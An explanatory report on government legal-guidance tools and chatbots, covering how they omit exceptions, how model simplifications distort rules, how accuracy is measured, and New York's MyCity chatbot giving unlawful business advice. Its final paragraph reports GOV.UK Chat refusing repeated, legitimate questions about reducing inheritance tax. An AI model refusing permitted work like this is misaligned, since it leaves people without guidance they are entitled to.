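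USCIS launched its virtual assistant, Emma, in December 2015, and by 2020 it had responded to more than 35 million inquiries. Users typed questions in their own words. The software identified the topic, displayed an answer that officials had written in advance, and opened a related web page. Emma therefore did not take users through branching questions that could have brought up a legal condition.

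Blank and Osofsky imagine a permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative. She types, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" Emma replied that permanent residents are free to travel and that an absence of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status", unless the resident no longer intends to make the United States her permanent home. The rest of the reply covered passports and green cards.

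This was a reasonable answer about her status as a permanent resident. However, she may hope to become a citizen, which generally requires five years of continuous residence. An absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless she can convince the agency otherwise. Emma's reply was incomplete rather than wrong, in the rough sense that correcting it means adding a sentence rather than removing one.

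The warning did exist on the agency's website. One way to find it was to click a link about "physical presence", read a long reply about a different requirement, and then read the web page that had opened underneath. The page that came with Emma's original answer also had the warning, but under a tab headed "What if my trip abroad will last longer than 1 year?", which someone planning to be away for eight months would have no reason to open.

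Emma could also discourage people unnecessarily. During the pandemic, some permanent residents were stuck abroad for over a year. Those who asked Emma about it got the same reply, which implies that a longer absence puts their status at risk. The page underneath advised getting a re-entry permit before leaving, which was too late for them. But a border agency spokesman told a reporter that officers judged such cases individually and took the travel restrictions into account. A resident who relied on Emma might never try to return. Blank and Osofsky accept that a fair answer was hard to write, since a promise of leniency could have led people to take serious risks.

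Some of Emma's simplifications were harmless. One answer described fiancé visas as a way "to speed up the immigration process", although they speed up entry to the country, not the permanent visa. Blank and Osofsky think this was unlikely to mislead anyone in a way that mattered.

### The defence that guidance should be correct for most people

In autumn 2021 Blank and Osofsky conducted ten interviews with federal officials about these tools. One official said testing had shown that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". Another said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. That official thought a tool could fail only by giving an approved answer on the wrong topic.

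Lawsky's *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* suggests that officials have this confidence because the tools cut existing publications into pieces and shorten them, and officials who trust the publications also trust the pieces. But a piece can mislead if the condition that limited it was in the next piece. The agencies' usual measures, which were surveys of users' experience and counts of how often a tool replied "I don't know", would not detect this. USCIS reported a "success rate" for Emma of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish, and the eight-month answer could easily have counted as a success.

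Blank and Osofsky suspect that the home-aide answer reflects a decision to give responses that are "correct for most taxpayers". The IRS has not announced such a policy, but there is a serious case for it. Most people who ask about household help don't need to know about chronic illness, and they may not follow a longer answer. Guidance that leaves out some details can also be much more useful than the law itself. Cauble cites a 1984 experiment in which accounting students answered questions more accurately and quickly using a commercial explanation of a tax provision than using its text.

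Extra detail can even cause errors. The sentence about refusing a prize, for example, may mislead Mindy. ITA puts that sentence after its main answer, "The prize or award is taxable", which makes her less likely to misapply it. But the same layout makes the right answer easier to miss for someone who did refuse a prize.

Cauble's 2026 study tested how people understand such guidance. She gave each of 2,191 American adults one of four tax situations, with guidance from an IRS publication, ITA or an imagined telephone call. Across the twelve groups, 29% to 95% of people reached a conclusion that was likely or possibly wrong, and 53% to 75% of those people were very or extremely confident. The range was almost the same among people who were probably right, 53% to 76%, so confidence was a poor guide to who had understood. The excerpts from publications had reading levels from US school grade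 6.9 to 12.6, but readability scores don't measure whether a text leaves out an exception.

Cauble's figures show that people in exceptional situations often fail to notice that the guidance doesn't fit them. This weakens the defence, which is stronger if those people can be relied on to look elsewhere. The figures don't measure how often ordinary taxpayers go wrong, because Cauble chose situations in which the guidance was likely to mislead.

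One of the four situations also casts doubt on the officials' belief that a tool is safe if it matches the agency's publications. In it, a man with breathing difficulties left a smoky city on his doctor's advice. Of the people who read Publication 502, 77% concluded that he could not deduct the trip, compared with 53% of those who went through ITA's questions. ITA users see that a doctor's advice may not be enough only if they have already answered that the trip was for medical care. The law on his case is unsettled, so neither conclusion was clearly right, but the two groups tended to form different beliefs about the same rule from the same agency's guidance.

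### When the exceptions fall on particular groups

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask ITA about household help, and 50 of them are paying for care that qualifies for the deduction. The answer "not deductible" is right for 95% of users, but it is wrong for every chronically ill person whose care plan qualifies. An agency could reasonably accept a 5% risk of error in return for a short answer if all users faced the same risk, but here a healthy person with a cleaner faces none. The 50 probably also have the most to lose, because daily care tends to cost far more than cleaning.

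Other errors are concentrated in the same way. Emma's answer about eight months abroad matters mainly to immigrants who have family in another country and want to become citizens. In a review that Cauble cites, the Government Accountability Office found outdated and inaccurate filing requirements on the non-English pages of the IRS website. Those errors would mislead only people who use those pages, many of whom can't easily check the English version.

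Cauble argues that people with good advisers are more likely to realise that their case is exceptional. In a 2021 survey, lower-income taxpayers were also more likely to say they trusted the IRS to help them understand their obligations. Even a wrong "yes" can do more harm to groups that are audited more often, and one study estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

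It is less clear that poorer people use the online tools more. In a 2017 survey, slightly over 60% of taxpayers with incomes above $50,000 said they were very likely to use the IRS website, compared with slightly over 40% of those with incomes below $20,000. The poorer group preferred the telephone and local offices. But they may get the same answers there, because the IRS built the original system for its telephone staff. Tax Notes' *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021) adds that developers of commercial tax software rely on IRS publications, and that the IRS also relies on them to train staff. Taxpayers who pay for help may also get advice based on these publications. In Cauble's survey of 143 professional tax preparers, 82% said they typically used IRS publications along with other sources.

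"Correct for most" is a reasonable standard when an exception is rare, has small consequences and affects people whom nobody could describe in advance. It is a poor standard when the affected group can be named, because a short clause can then alert them. "Unless the care is for someone who is chronically ill" takes ten words, and "a trip of six months or more can affect your application for citizenship" would have been enough for Emma. A short answer can't include twenty exceptions, but an agency could choose which to include based on how much people stand to lose as well as how many are affected.

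### Remedies

Blank and Osofsky wrote *Automated legal guidance at federal agencies* for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on government procedure. They accept that much of the problem is not the agencies' fault, because agencies have to explain complex law to people with little capacity to understand it, often without the money to offer personal help. In June 2022 the Conference adopted twenty recommendations based on the report.

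In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies' guidance tools show users when the law is unsettled or conflicts with the guidance, with links to the contrary sources where possible. They also recommend that agencies date answers, keep a public archive of changes, and publish their complete decision trees. They want outside experts to evaluate the tools, agencies to study who uses them, and users to be able to reach a person when a tool can't answer their questions. Other proposals would let users rely on the guidance in disputes with the agency.

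Cauble supports publishing the trees so readers could see questions that ITA hides. She warns that a full tree would be harder to use and that some readers would misapply the extra details. She also recommends testing guidance on lay readers, because experts might not have predicted some of the misreadings in her survey. Lawsky would go further than Blank and Osofsky and publish all the code and prewritten answers, so outsiders could systematically check where a tool differs from other guidance. Wallace would rather give better AI tools to trained staff who deal with the public.

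Archives and published trees would mostly help researchers and advisers, who could find errors for other people. A lay user gains more from a warning inside the answer, if it names the fact to check. Lawsky doubts that general disclosures are enough, because a tool that replies to a person's own question can seem to be giving personal advice in a way that a printed publication does not.

### What a chatbot inherits

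People wrote all the guidance that contained these errors. Blank and Osofsky did the research for *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025) from 2019 to 2023, when the federal tools they studied only selected from prewritten text. Zelenak reports that agencies avoided generative AI because it might invent answers, which would be especially embarrassing for a government.

The official page may itself depart from the law, so a chatbot can mislead users even when it follows the page faithfully. A faithful answer from the IRS's *Publication 502* would give someone like Mrs Watkins the impression that her trip to Florida doesn't count, and comparing the answer with the publication wouldn't reveal the error. Consulting a second official source might not either, because the publication refers readers with further questions to the Interactive Tax Assistant, which gives the same result for a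 trip without medical services.

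## What language models drop or change when they simplify a rule

A language model can repeat the gaps in official guidance, but it can also add errors of its own when it simplifies a legal text, even a complete one. These errors are easier to study than wrong answers to open questions because researchers can compare the simplified text with the original line by line.

### Five kinds of error

Each rewrite in the table changes one thing in this invented rule: "The council may pay a heating grant to a tenant with a dependent child who applies by 31 March, unless the rent includes heating."

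| Error | Rewritten rule | Who it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The council may pay a heating grant to a tenant with a dependent child who applies by 31 March." | A tenant whose rent includes heating |
| Insertion | "The council may pay a heating grant to a tenant with a dependent child who applies online by 31 March, unless the rent includes heating." | A tenant with no internet access |
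| Changed legal force | "The council must pay a heating grant to a tenant with a dependent child who applies by 31 March, unless the rent includes heating." | A tenant who spends the money before the council decides |
| Wrong synonym for a legal term | "The council may pay a heating grant to a tenant with a young child who applies by 31 March, unless the rent includes heating." | The parent of a dependent 17-year-old |
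| One reading of an ambiguous rule | "The council may pay a heating grant to a tenant with a dependent child who posts the form by 31 March, unless the rent includes heating." | A tenant whose form arrives on 2 April |

Real examples can be subtler. One Quebec insurance clause cancels an exclusion "under the following conditions". *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) includes a rewrite in which GPT-4-turbo changed this to "under certain conditions". The reader still learns that there are conditions, but not that the policy goes on to list them.

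The same paper gives an example of an unsafe synonym. In Quebec law, an automobile runs on mechanical power, while a vehicle may also run on human power. A policy that covers "your automobile" therefore doesn't cover a bicycle, but if it is rewritten to say "your vehicle", it seems to.

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), which uses models to turn legal text into logical rules, reports a case in which permission to close a complaint with the consumer's consent became a duty to close it. Later versions of the prompt did not produce this error. Models also sometimes joined conditions with "and" where the law had "or", which in effect adds a requirement because people must then meet both conditions.

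*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses models that settle on one meaning for a term with several legitimate ones. The judge in an American insurance dispute asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". It answered yes without qualification, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. The paper recommends that systems show alternative readings or ask the user to clarify. For a deadline, it is often easier to give advice that is safe on either reading. "Make sure we have your form by 31 March" works whether the form must be posted or received by then, as long as nobody uses it to turn away a tenant who posted the form on time.

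### The Dutch government letters

Beks van Raaij, Podoynitsyna and Kolkman (2024), in *Clearer Governmental Communication*, tested whether software could simplify official letters without losing their legal content. They took the six hardest of 200 letters from Dutch public bodies, three about finance and three about care. They simplified each letter with a program that replaced jargon using a list of definitions, with a small language model, RoBERTa, trained on the same list, and with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which was current in early 2023 and is now several generations old.

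A legal expert and a linguist reviewed the results. The researchers also calculated each version's similarity to the original and its score on LiNT, a Dutch readability formula.

| System | Readability formula | Similarity to original | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon replacement | Almost unchanged | Very high | Almost identical to the original, with some errors |
| RoBERTa | All six letters at the easiest level | Low | Meaning lost |
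| ChatGPT | Four letters harder, two easier | Varied | Legally and linguistically sufficient |

The scores were a poor guide to quality. The jargon program came closest to the originals because it changed only about three words per letter, and one of its changes turned "mogelijk" (possible) into "monu", which isn't a word. RoBERTa's letters were the most readable according to LiNT, but RoBERTa replaced "besluit" (decision) with "antwoord" (response). Dutch citizens can formally object to a decision, so someone who thinks they have only received a response may miss the chance to object.

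Only ChatGPT's letters passed the review. The legal expert concluded that they kept the important legal information. The linguist found them correct and easier to read, with related words closer together.

Earlier prompts had lost information, and asking ChatGPT to make a letter more comprehensible worked better than asking it to simplify the letter. The final prompt told ChatGPT to turn the letter into bullet points and then write an easy text from them, because the bullet points had kept all the important information. The paper says the researchers made this change in response to the expert review, so it is unclear whether the legal expert approved the exact letters that readers later received. The researchers checked the contact details by hand and restored any that differed from the original.

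The researchers tested only the three care letters on readers. In February and March 2023 they recruited 72 adults online. Each read all three letters in a random mix of original and ChatGPT versions, which gave 216 observations. Participants imagined helping an aunt who wanted a stairlift. The letters covered the help available from her municipality, the rules for a personal care budget, and the decision on her application.

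With the ChatGPT versions, average scores rose by more than 20% on questions about meaning and by 19% on questions about what to do, both to above 90%. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points. The increases remained significant after the researchers allowed for differences between readers, such as age. Older people did worse on the questions about what to do.

These are large gains, and most readers of a letter need to know what to do. But a test like this detects a lost condition only if a question covers it, and the two experts who reviewed the letters also wrote the questions. The readers were also not typical of people who struggle with official letters. The paper's summary statistics imply that about 50 of the 72 were highly educated and only 13 had a low level of education.

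Research on newer models often doesn't check whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning. Briva-Iglesias and Peñuelas Gil (2025), in *Simplifying healthcare communication*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 consent forms for cancer treatment. By one readability formula, the average reading level fell from US school grade 13.9 to 11.3 with a simple prompt, and to 12.1 with a detailed prompt that included official plain-language advice. The study assessed the rewrites only with formulas, so the simple prompt may have scored a lower grade because it produced clearer sentences or because it dropped difficult details.

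### Missing exceptions in Vietnamese law

Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, counted what models left out. Le selected 60 difficult articles from Vietnam's penal code, civil code and land law, including many with multiple conditions and exceptions. Le asked four models, all now old, to explain each article to a layperson in simple terms and give a practical example. Each model did this twice, for 120 explanations per model and 480 in total. Two law students independently checked each explanation for nine types of error, and disagreements were settled in a group discussion.

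| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a core element | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Omits an exception or limit | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Invents information | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Misinterprets a legal term | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Oversimplifies | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves out a rule the article refers to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts itself | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
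| Gives an irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| Gives an example with the wrong legal result | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| **Total** | **168** | **196** | **141** | **89** |

The models differed widely in how often they made most errors, but all omitted exceptions at a similar rate, about one for every six explanations. Even Grok-1, which never left out a core element, left out 21 exceptions. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary legal text, since Le chose articles partly because they contained exceptions.

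Lay readers had little chance of noticing these errors. Le asked 253 non-experts to rate the explanations for readability, and every model averaged at least 4.4 out of 5. The students' overall accuracy ratings were also a poor guide to errors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average accuracy rating, 4.71 out of 5, but also made the most errors. Completeness made up only 30% of that rating, so an explanation could omit an exception and still score well.

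Irrelevant and wrong examples account for 167 of the 594 errors. Examples help readers because they can compare their own situation with them. But an example with the wrong legal result gives a wrong answer to everyone in that situation, even if the explanation above it is right. Le suggests that legal professionals review the examples from all models.

Some governments want to use AI to simplify the law itself, and one American state has claimed to have cut a third of its code this way. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) tested models on questions drawn from a survey of state labour law that government lawyers update every year. The models were useful for preliminary research, but their accuracy was far below what advocates of fully automatic simplification had promised. Dropping a condition from a statute is more serious than dropping it from a leaflet, because people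 can then no longer look it up in the law.

### Why similarity scores miss a reversed rule

Expert review is slow, so developers want an automatic score for whether a rewrite keeps the legal meaning. The oldest scores count shared words. Suppose the original is "You must report a change of address within ten days." Changing "must" to "may" removes the duty but keeps nine of the ten words. "If you move, tell us in 10 days or less" keeps the duty but shares only "you" and "days" with the original, so a word-overlap score would rate it lower than the version with "may".

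Newer scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words or sentences, which makes them better at recognising synonyms. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) tested seven of them on 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, such as changing "must" to "may" or "before" to "after". Baral measured each score's drop after an edit as a share of the gap between its values for an identical sentence and an unrelated one. On average, the scores dropped by only 2% to 4% of that gap.

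Beauchemin and colleagues tried to build a better score from law students' ratings. They had GPT-4-turbo simplify 297 clauses from Quebec insurance forms, and five students rated how well each rewrite kept the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. The students first chose a band: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). Starting from the top of the band, they subtracted a point for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent use of a term or contradiction of the source. The researchers called the rated clauses FrJUDGE and used them to train JUDGEBERT, a small language model that predicts the average rating from the original clause and its rewrite.

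On clauses not used in training, JUDGEBERT's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' average, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore, where 1 would be a perfect match. A second version of JUDGEBERT reached 0.97, and BERTScore reached 0.94, on a test that also included pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones, which are easy to tell apart. The 0.74 is therefore the better guide to how JUDGEBERT handles real rewrites.

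The students' ratings are an unreliable standard. Any two students gave the same rating only 26% of the time. When Baral reanalysed the data, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart for 63% of the clauses. On average, each student's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the mean of the other four. The students may have disagreed partly because they saw each clause without the rest of the contract.

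Baral also found that the difference in length between the two texts, without any measure of meaning, correlated at 0.64 with the average rating. Omission was the most common error, and omissions make a text shorter. A score can therefore agree quite well with people by detecting missing words and still miss a change from "may" to "must". Baral did not run JUDGEBERT on the small edits, so it is unclear whether JUDGEBERT would catch them.

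*Entailment*, which tests whether each text follows logically from the other, did much better. If the rewrite doesn't follow from the original, the model has added or changed something. If the original doesn't follow from the rewrite, the model has dropped or changed something. The entailment score fell by 67% of its range after an edit. However, Baral did not test harmless paraphrases, so the method might also raise many false alarms.

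Scores from a chatbot model acting as judge, with the students' rating rules in its prompt, fell by 37%. The model still gave the edited clauses an average of 6.7 out of 10, because those rules deduct one point for a reversal, as for any other error. It gave much higher scores when "must" replaced "may" (8.0) than when "may" replaced "must" (4.7). In the heating example, it could easily approve the version that promises every qualifying tenant a grant. Baral recommends using such scores only to decide which clauses a person should review first.

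### Checking each condition separately

A more direct method is to list the conditions in the original and check the rewrite for each one. *Gavel* (2026) evaluates summaries of court cases. For each item on a checklist, a model copies the exact words that support it, or leaves the item empty if there are none, and then compares what the two texts contain. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) uses a similar checklist of 26 items, designed with legal researchers.

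The American rule that lets some temporary workers keep working for up to 240 days shows how this could work for a simplified rule. Suppose a model produces this version:

> If your employer has asked for an extension, you can keep working for 240 days after your stay runs out. Carry a copy of the receipt.

The checker first lists the conditions and limits from the legal text alone, so that the rewrite can't influence the list. For each item, it then copies the matching words from the rewrite and compares them with the rule.

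| Condition or limit in the rule | Matching words in the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The worker is in a listed class | None | Missing |
| Someone filed for the extension in time | "has asked for an extension" | Deadline missing |
| The work is for the same employer | None | Missing |
| Permission lasts up to 240 days | "for 240 days" | Maximum turned into a fixed period |
| Permission ends if the government refuses | None | Missing |
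| Earlier limits on the job still apply | None | Missing |

Checking the rule against the rewrite catches omissions. To find insertions, the editor has to trace each statement in the rewrite back to the rule. For example, "Carry a copy of the receipt" has no source in the legal text. It may be sensible advice, but the editor should find a source for it or remove it.

The next step is to check the words that connect the conditions. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), which breaks safety regulations into conditions that software can check in images, includes a prompt for reviewing each breakdown. A breakdown loses marks for a wrong "and" or "or" and for any exception it doesn't label as one. For a simplified rule, the reviewer should also compare every "may", "must" and "can" with the original.

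The editor can then repair the text and run the check again:

> If your type of visa is on this list and your employer asked for an extension before your stay ran out, you can keep working for the same employer for up to 240 days after it ran out. Any limits on your job still apply. If the government refuses the extension, you must stop.

Finally, it helps to test both versions on invented people, such as a worker whose employer filed a day late and another who gets a refusal on day 60. The instruction to keep working applies to both of them in the first version but not in the repaired one, which is about twice as long even without the list of visa types.

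The check depends on a complete and accurate list of conditions. A definition or exception in another part of the law is easy to miss, and a model that misreads the rule may write a faulty list and then approve a rewrite with the same error. A lawyer could approve the list, which takes far less time than reviewing every answer because one list serves for all rewrites of the same rule. Developers can test how well software extracts conditions using *ANNOTARES* (2026), a set of German statutory sentences that people have labelled by logical structure.

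There is little direct evidence yet on how many errors these checks would catch in explanations of benefits or immigration rules. The Dutch researchers' success with bullet points suggests that listing the content first helps, though they compared prompts only informally. They also wanted an automatic check for missing information before anyone used their system. *In With the Old* (2026) sets up an experiment on a related task, in which a model compares a user's draft with a list of requirements, prompts the user for anything missing and adds it to the text.

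Strict instructions are an easier safeguard, but they protect only the details they mention. One prompt in *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025), written for readers with intellectual disabilities, tells the model not to add information, change dates or replace "2000 people" with "many people", but it doesn't tell the model to keep exceptions.

An editor also can't rely on a checklist alone to decide which conditions belong in a short answer. A leaflet for H-1B workers can safely leave out the list of visa types, because every reader's visa is on it, but it should keep the condition about refused extensions, because that could happen to any of them. With a checklist, the editor at least has to choose what to omit, and someone else can question each choice.

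## How chatbots answer from official pages and where they go wrong

Unlike an editor checking a simplified rule, a chatbot first has to find the legal text, often among tens of thousands of pages. If it picks the wrong page, its answer will be wrong even if it summarizes that page perfectly. Many government chatbots use retrieval to find the text. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes each step in Britain's official chatbot.

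### From question to links

Before users ask questions, GDS filters pages to favour authoritative, current ones, then cuts each page into sections. Each section keeps its headings, because a passage that begins "You must register by 5 October" could otherwise be about several different taxes. But an exception can be in a different section from its rule, and the model may receive only one of them.

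When a question arrives, a language model classifies it, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something that official guidance can answer. This is difficult if the question is very short. In June 2025, 12% of questions to AI Answers, the Canadian government's chatbot, were only one or two words long, according to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025). Old messages can also make answers less accurate. GOV.UK Chat uses them as context, and *About GOV.UK Chat* suggests clearing them before changing the subject.

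The software then searches for relevant passages by representing the question and each passage as lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists, so it picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A search for "Can I work while my visa is being renewed?" can therefore find a passage that only mentions "status" and "authorized period of stay". However, a passage can be close in meaning and still be about someone else's case. If the closest passage is about renewing permit cards, an H-1B worker gets an accurate account of a page that doesn't apply to them.

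The search can also return an *outdated page*. GDS adjusts the ranking by type of document so that more current guidance comes first. AI Answers downloads pages when a user asks a question, so it doesn't rely on old copies. Neither method helps if the official page itself is out of date. The Canada.ca Experience Office reports that during one trial of AI Answers, staff at the employment department discovered that their own website had outdated instructions for submitting forms.

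The model then drafts an answer under instructions to use only those passages. It can *misread the right page*, usually by drawing a conclusion that the page doesn't support. It can also give a *partial answer*, which omits a condition or leaves part of the question unanswered. GOV.UK Chat is designed to give a partial answer in some cases where the guidance has no complete one. That is sensible as long as the reader can tell that something is missing.

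In GOV.UK Chat, a further filter checks the draft answer before the user sees it. Such a filter can compare the draft with the passages the search returned, but it won't detect that the draft omits a condition if the search missed the passage containing it. The filter can also block a useful answer.

Finally, the user gets links to the sources. In the Canadian trials, reviewers most often asked for links to the specific page users needed, since many links led only to a general topic page. Assistants that search the whole web can also link to unofficial sites. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT and Perplexity answered a question about claiming a British tax refund with links to paid refund companies alongside the free government service.

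### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI services, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law.

One question was whether an employer could take a cut of a worker's tips. The chatbot answered yes. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the whole answer, which has three parts:

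1. Employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer.
2. Employers must report those tips too.
3. Therefore, the employer may take a portion of the tips.

The chatbot attributed the reporting rules to the city's page on payroll and tip reporting. Its conclusion doesn't follow from those rules, because a duty to report tips doesn't give an employer the right to keep them. New York's labour law forbids employers to demand or accept any part of a worker's tips. Quartz got a similar answer, so the error wasn't limited to one reply.

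The search had apparently found a page about tips, but not one about who may keep them, and the model answered that part without a source. The link made things worse because it led to a real city page that didn't address the question. A business owner who saw the reporting rules there could easily have taken them as support for the whole answer. Checking each statement against the page would have caught the error, since nothing there supports the last statement.

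The chatbot also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour after the rate had risen to $16, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot*. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) adds that the chatbot said employers could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it first assessed the damage and told customers.

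Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said that finding such problems was a normal part of introducing new technology. The city posted a stronger disclaimer telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the chatbot then answered yes when reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice.

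The city later improved some answers and seems to have restricted the questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it added material from 311, the city's general information service. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the answers were still unreliable. In one set of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it left 23 unanswered. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot said it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again in the same words. A question about summer camps failed with "kid 5 year old" but worked with "5 year old kid".

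The city's technology office disagreed and claimed an accuracy above 95%. The auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71%) rated it negatively. The technology office preferred to divide the negative ratings by the total number of questions, more than 2,200, which gives about 2%. That counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. But the 70 people who chose to leave a rating are a poor sample too, since annoyed users may be more likely to do so.

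In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had removed it by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*.

### What the official accuracy figures count

Britain tested its chatbot much more thoroughly before release. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), covers two public pilots. 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, which GDS credits to its data scientists and better language models.

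GDS has subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content. Many of the answers counted as inaccurate addressed only part of the question. The 10% therefore includes both false statements and omissions, and GDS doesn't report how many of either could have led someone to a wrong decision.

A user's chance of getting an accurate answer from GOV.UK Chat may be lower than its 90% accuracy rate, because the chatbot doesn't answer every question. It answered 88% of in-scope questions after GDS enabled it to ask for clarification. If the 90% covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Failing to answer is usually less harmful than answering wrongly, but the user still has to look elsewhere.

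GDS made the chatbot available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported that the chatbot performed as well as in the pilot but gave no new figure. Tax and benefits were among the popular topics in July, according to the Government Digital Service (2026). Both subjects have many conditions. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026), published in August, still calls the chatbot experimental. It also describes how designers condensed three introductory messages about the technology and its possible errors into one to fit a phone screen.

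Canada's AI Answers has higher official scores, but the Canada.ca Experience Office also publishes a lower figure, the share of answers that were fully correct and useful.

| Trial | Questions | Accuracy | Fully correct and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 66% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 80.5% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | Not given |

In the second trial, about one answer in seven was neither an error nor fully correct and useful. Some of these would probably have counted as inaccurate in Britain, so the Canadian 95% doesn't show that AI Answers is better than GOV.UK Chat.

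The office also gives conflicting figures for how many answers experts checked in the first trial: 800 in one place and 13% of the questions, or about 230, in another. Its total for all three trials fits the smaller number. In the third trial, software rather than people scored 174 of the 1,155 answers in the sample. Immigration was the largest subject in the first two trials, with 42% and 38% of questions, but the office reports no separate accuracy figure for it.

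The auditor general's staff asked Charlie, the Canadian tax agency's chatbot, six questions. It got two right, while other public AI tools got five right, according to a passage quoted in a parliamentary committee and recorded by openparliament.ca. Six questions are too few for a precise comparison. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) notes that Charlie was a rule-based system, so it didn't fail by inventing text. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers* reports that the agency moved Charlie to generative AI that November, after tests put its accuracy near 90%.

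Global News' *CRA gave accurate tax info to 17% of individual callers* (2025) reports that the agency's human staff answered accurately only 17% of the time when auditors phoned with general questions about individual taxes. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) found that only 18% of callers reached an agent within 15 minutes in 2024–25. A chatbot that makes some mistakes may still be better than the help people would otherwise get.

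### A landlord's question

Independent tests of GOV.UK Chat are much smaller than the official ones, but they give examples of the errors. Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the British consumer organisation Which?, asked it about tax on rental income. The answer was good on the basics, explaining that rent is taxable, that the first £1,000 is tax-free, and that new landlords must register by 5 October.

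It did not mention that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and their actual expenses. The official page *Tax-free allowances on property and trading income* states that anyone who deducts the allowance can't deduct other expenses as well.

Suppose a landlord receives £6,000 in rent and has £3,000 in expenses, none of them mortgage interest, which has its own rules. Her salary uses up her personal allowance, and she pays the basic rate of income tax. For 2026–27 that rate is 20% in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to a table from the accountancy firm Pro Tax Accountant.

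| She deducts | Taxable amount | Tax | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The £1,000 allowance | £5,000 | £1,000 | Yes |
| Her £3,000 expenses | £3,000 | £600 | Yes |
| Both | £2,000 | £400 | No |

A taxpayer who pays 20% tax and has £3,000 of expenses could misread "the first £1,000 is tax-free" in two ways. If she treats the £1,000 as an extra deduction, she claims it on top of her expenses and pays £200 too little. If she treats it as the only deduction, she pays £400 too much. At the higher rate of 40%, both amounts double. The overpayment is less likely to be noticed, because a return that claims only the allowance is valid. One sentence would have prevented both mistakes: "You can deduct either £1,000 or your actual expenses, whichever is higher, but not both."

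Flanagan also criticised the answer for leaving out Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system. This omission matters less because the system has applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people with more than £50,000 in income. A landlord with £6,000 in rent can ignore it unless she also has a substantial business.

When Flanagan asked about Making Tax Digital directly, the chatbot gave a detailed answer with the thresholds and dates. It could evidently find the rules, but it hadn't mentioned them when answering her first question. This is a general weakness of retrieval, because the search finds passages that resemble the question, and people can't ask about a rule they have never heard of.

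The chatbot could also be too cautious. Flanagan asked it several times how to reduce inheritance tax, and it refused each time. On the third attempt, she got a message that the response didn't meet the content guidelines, which suggests the system had drafted an answer and then blocked it.

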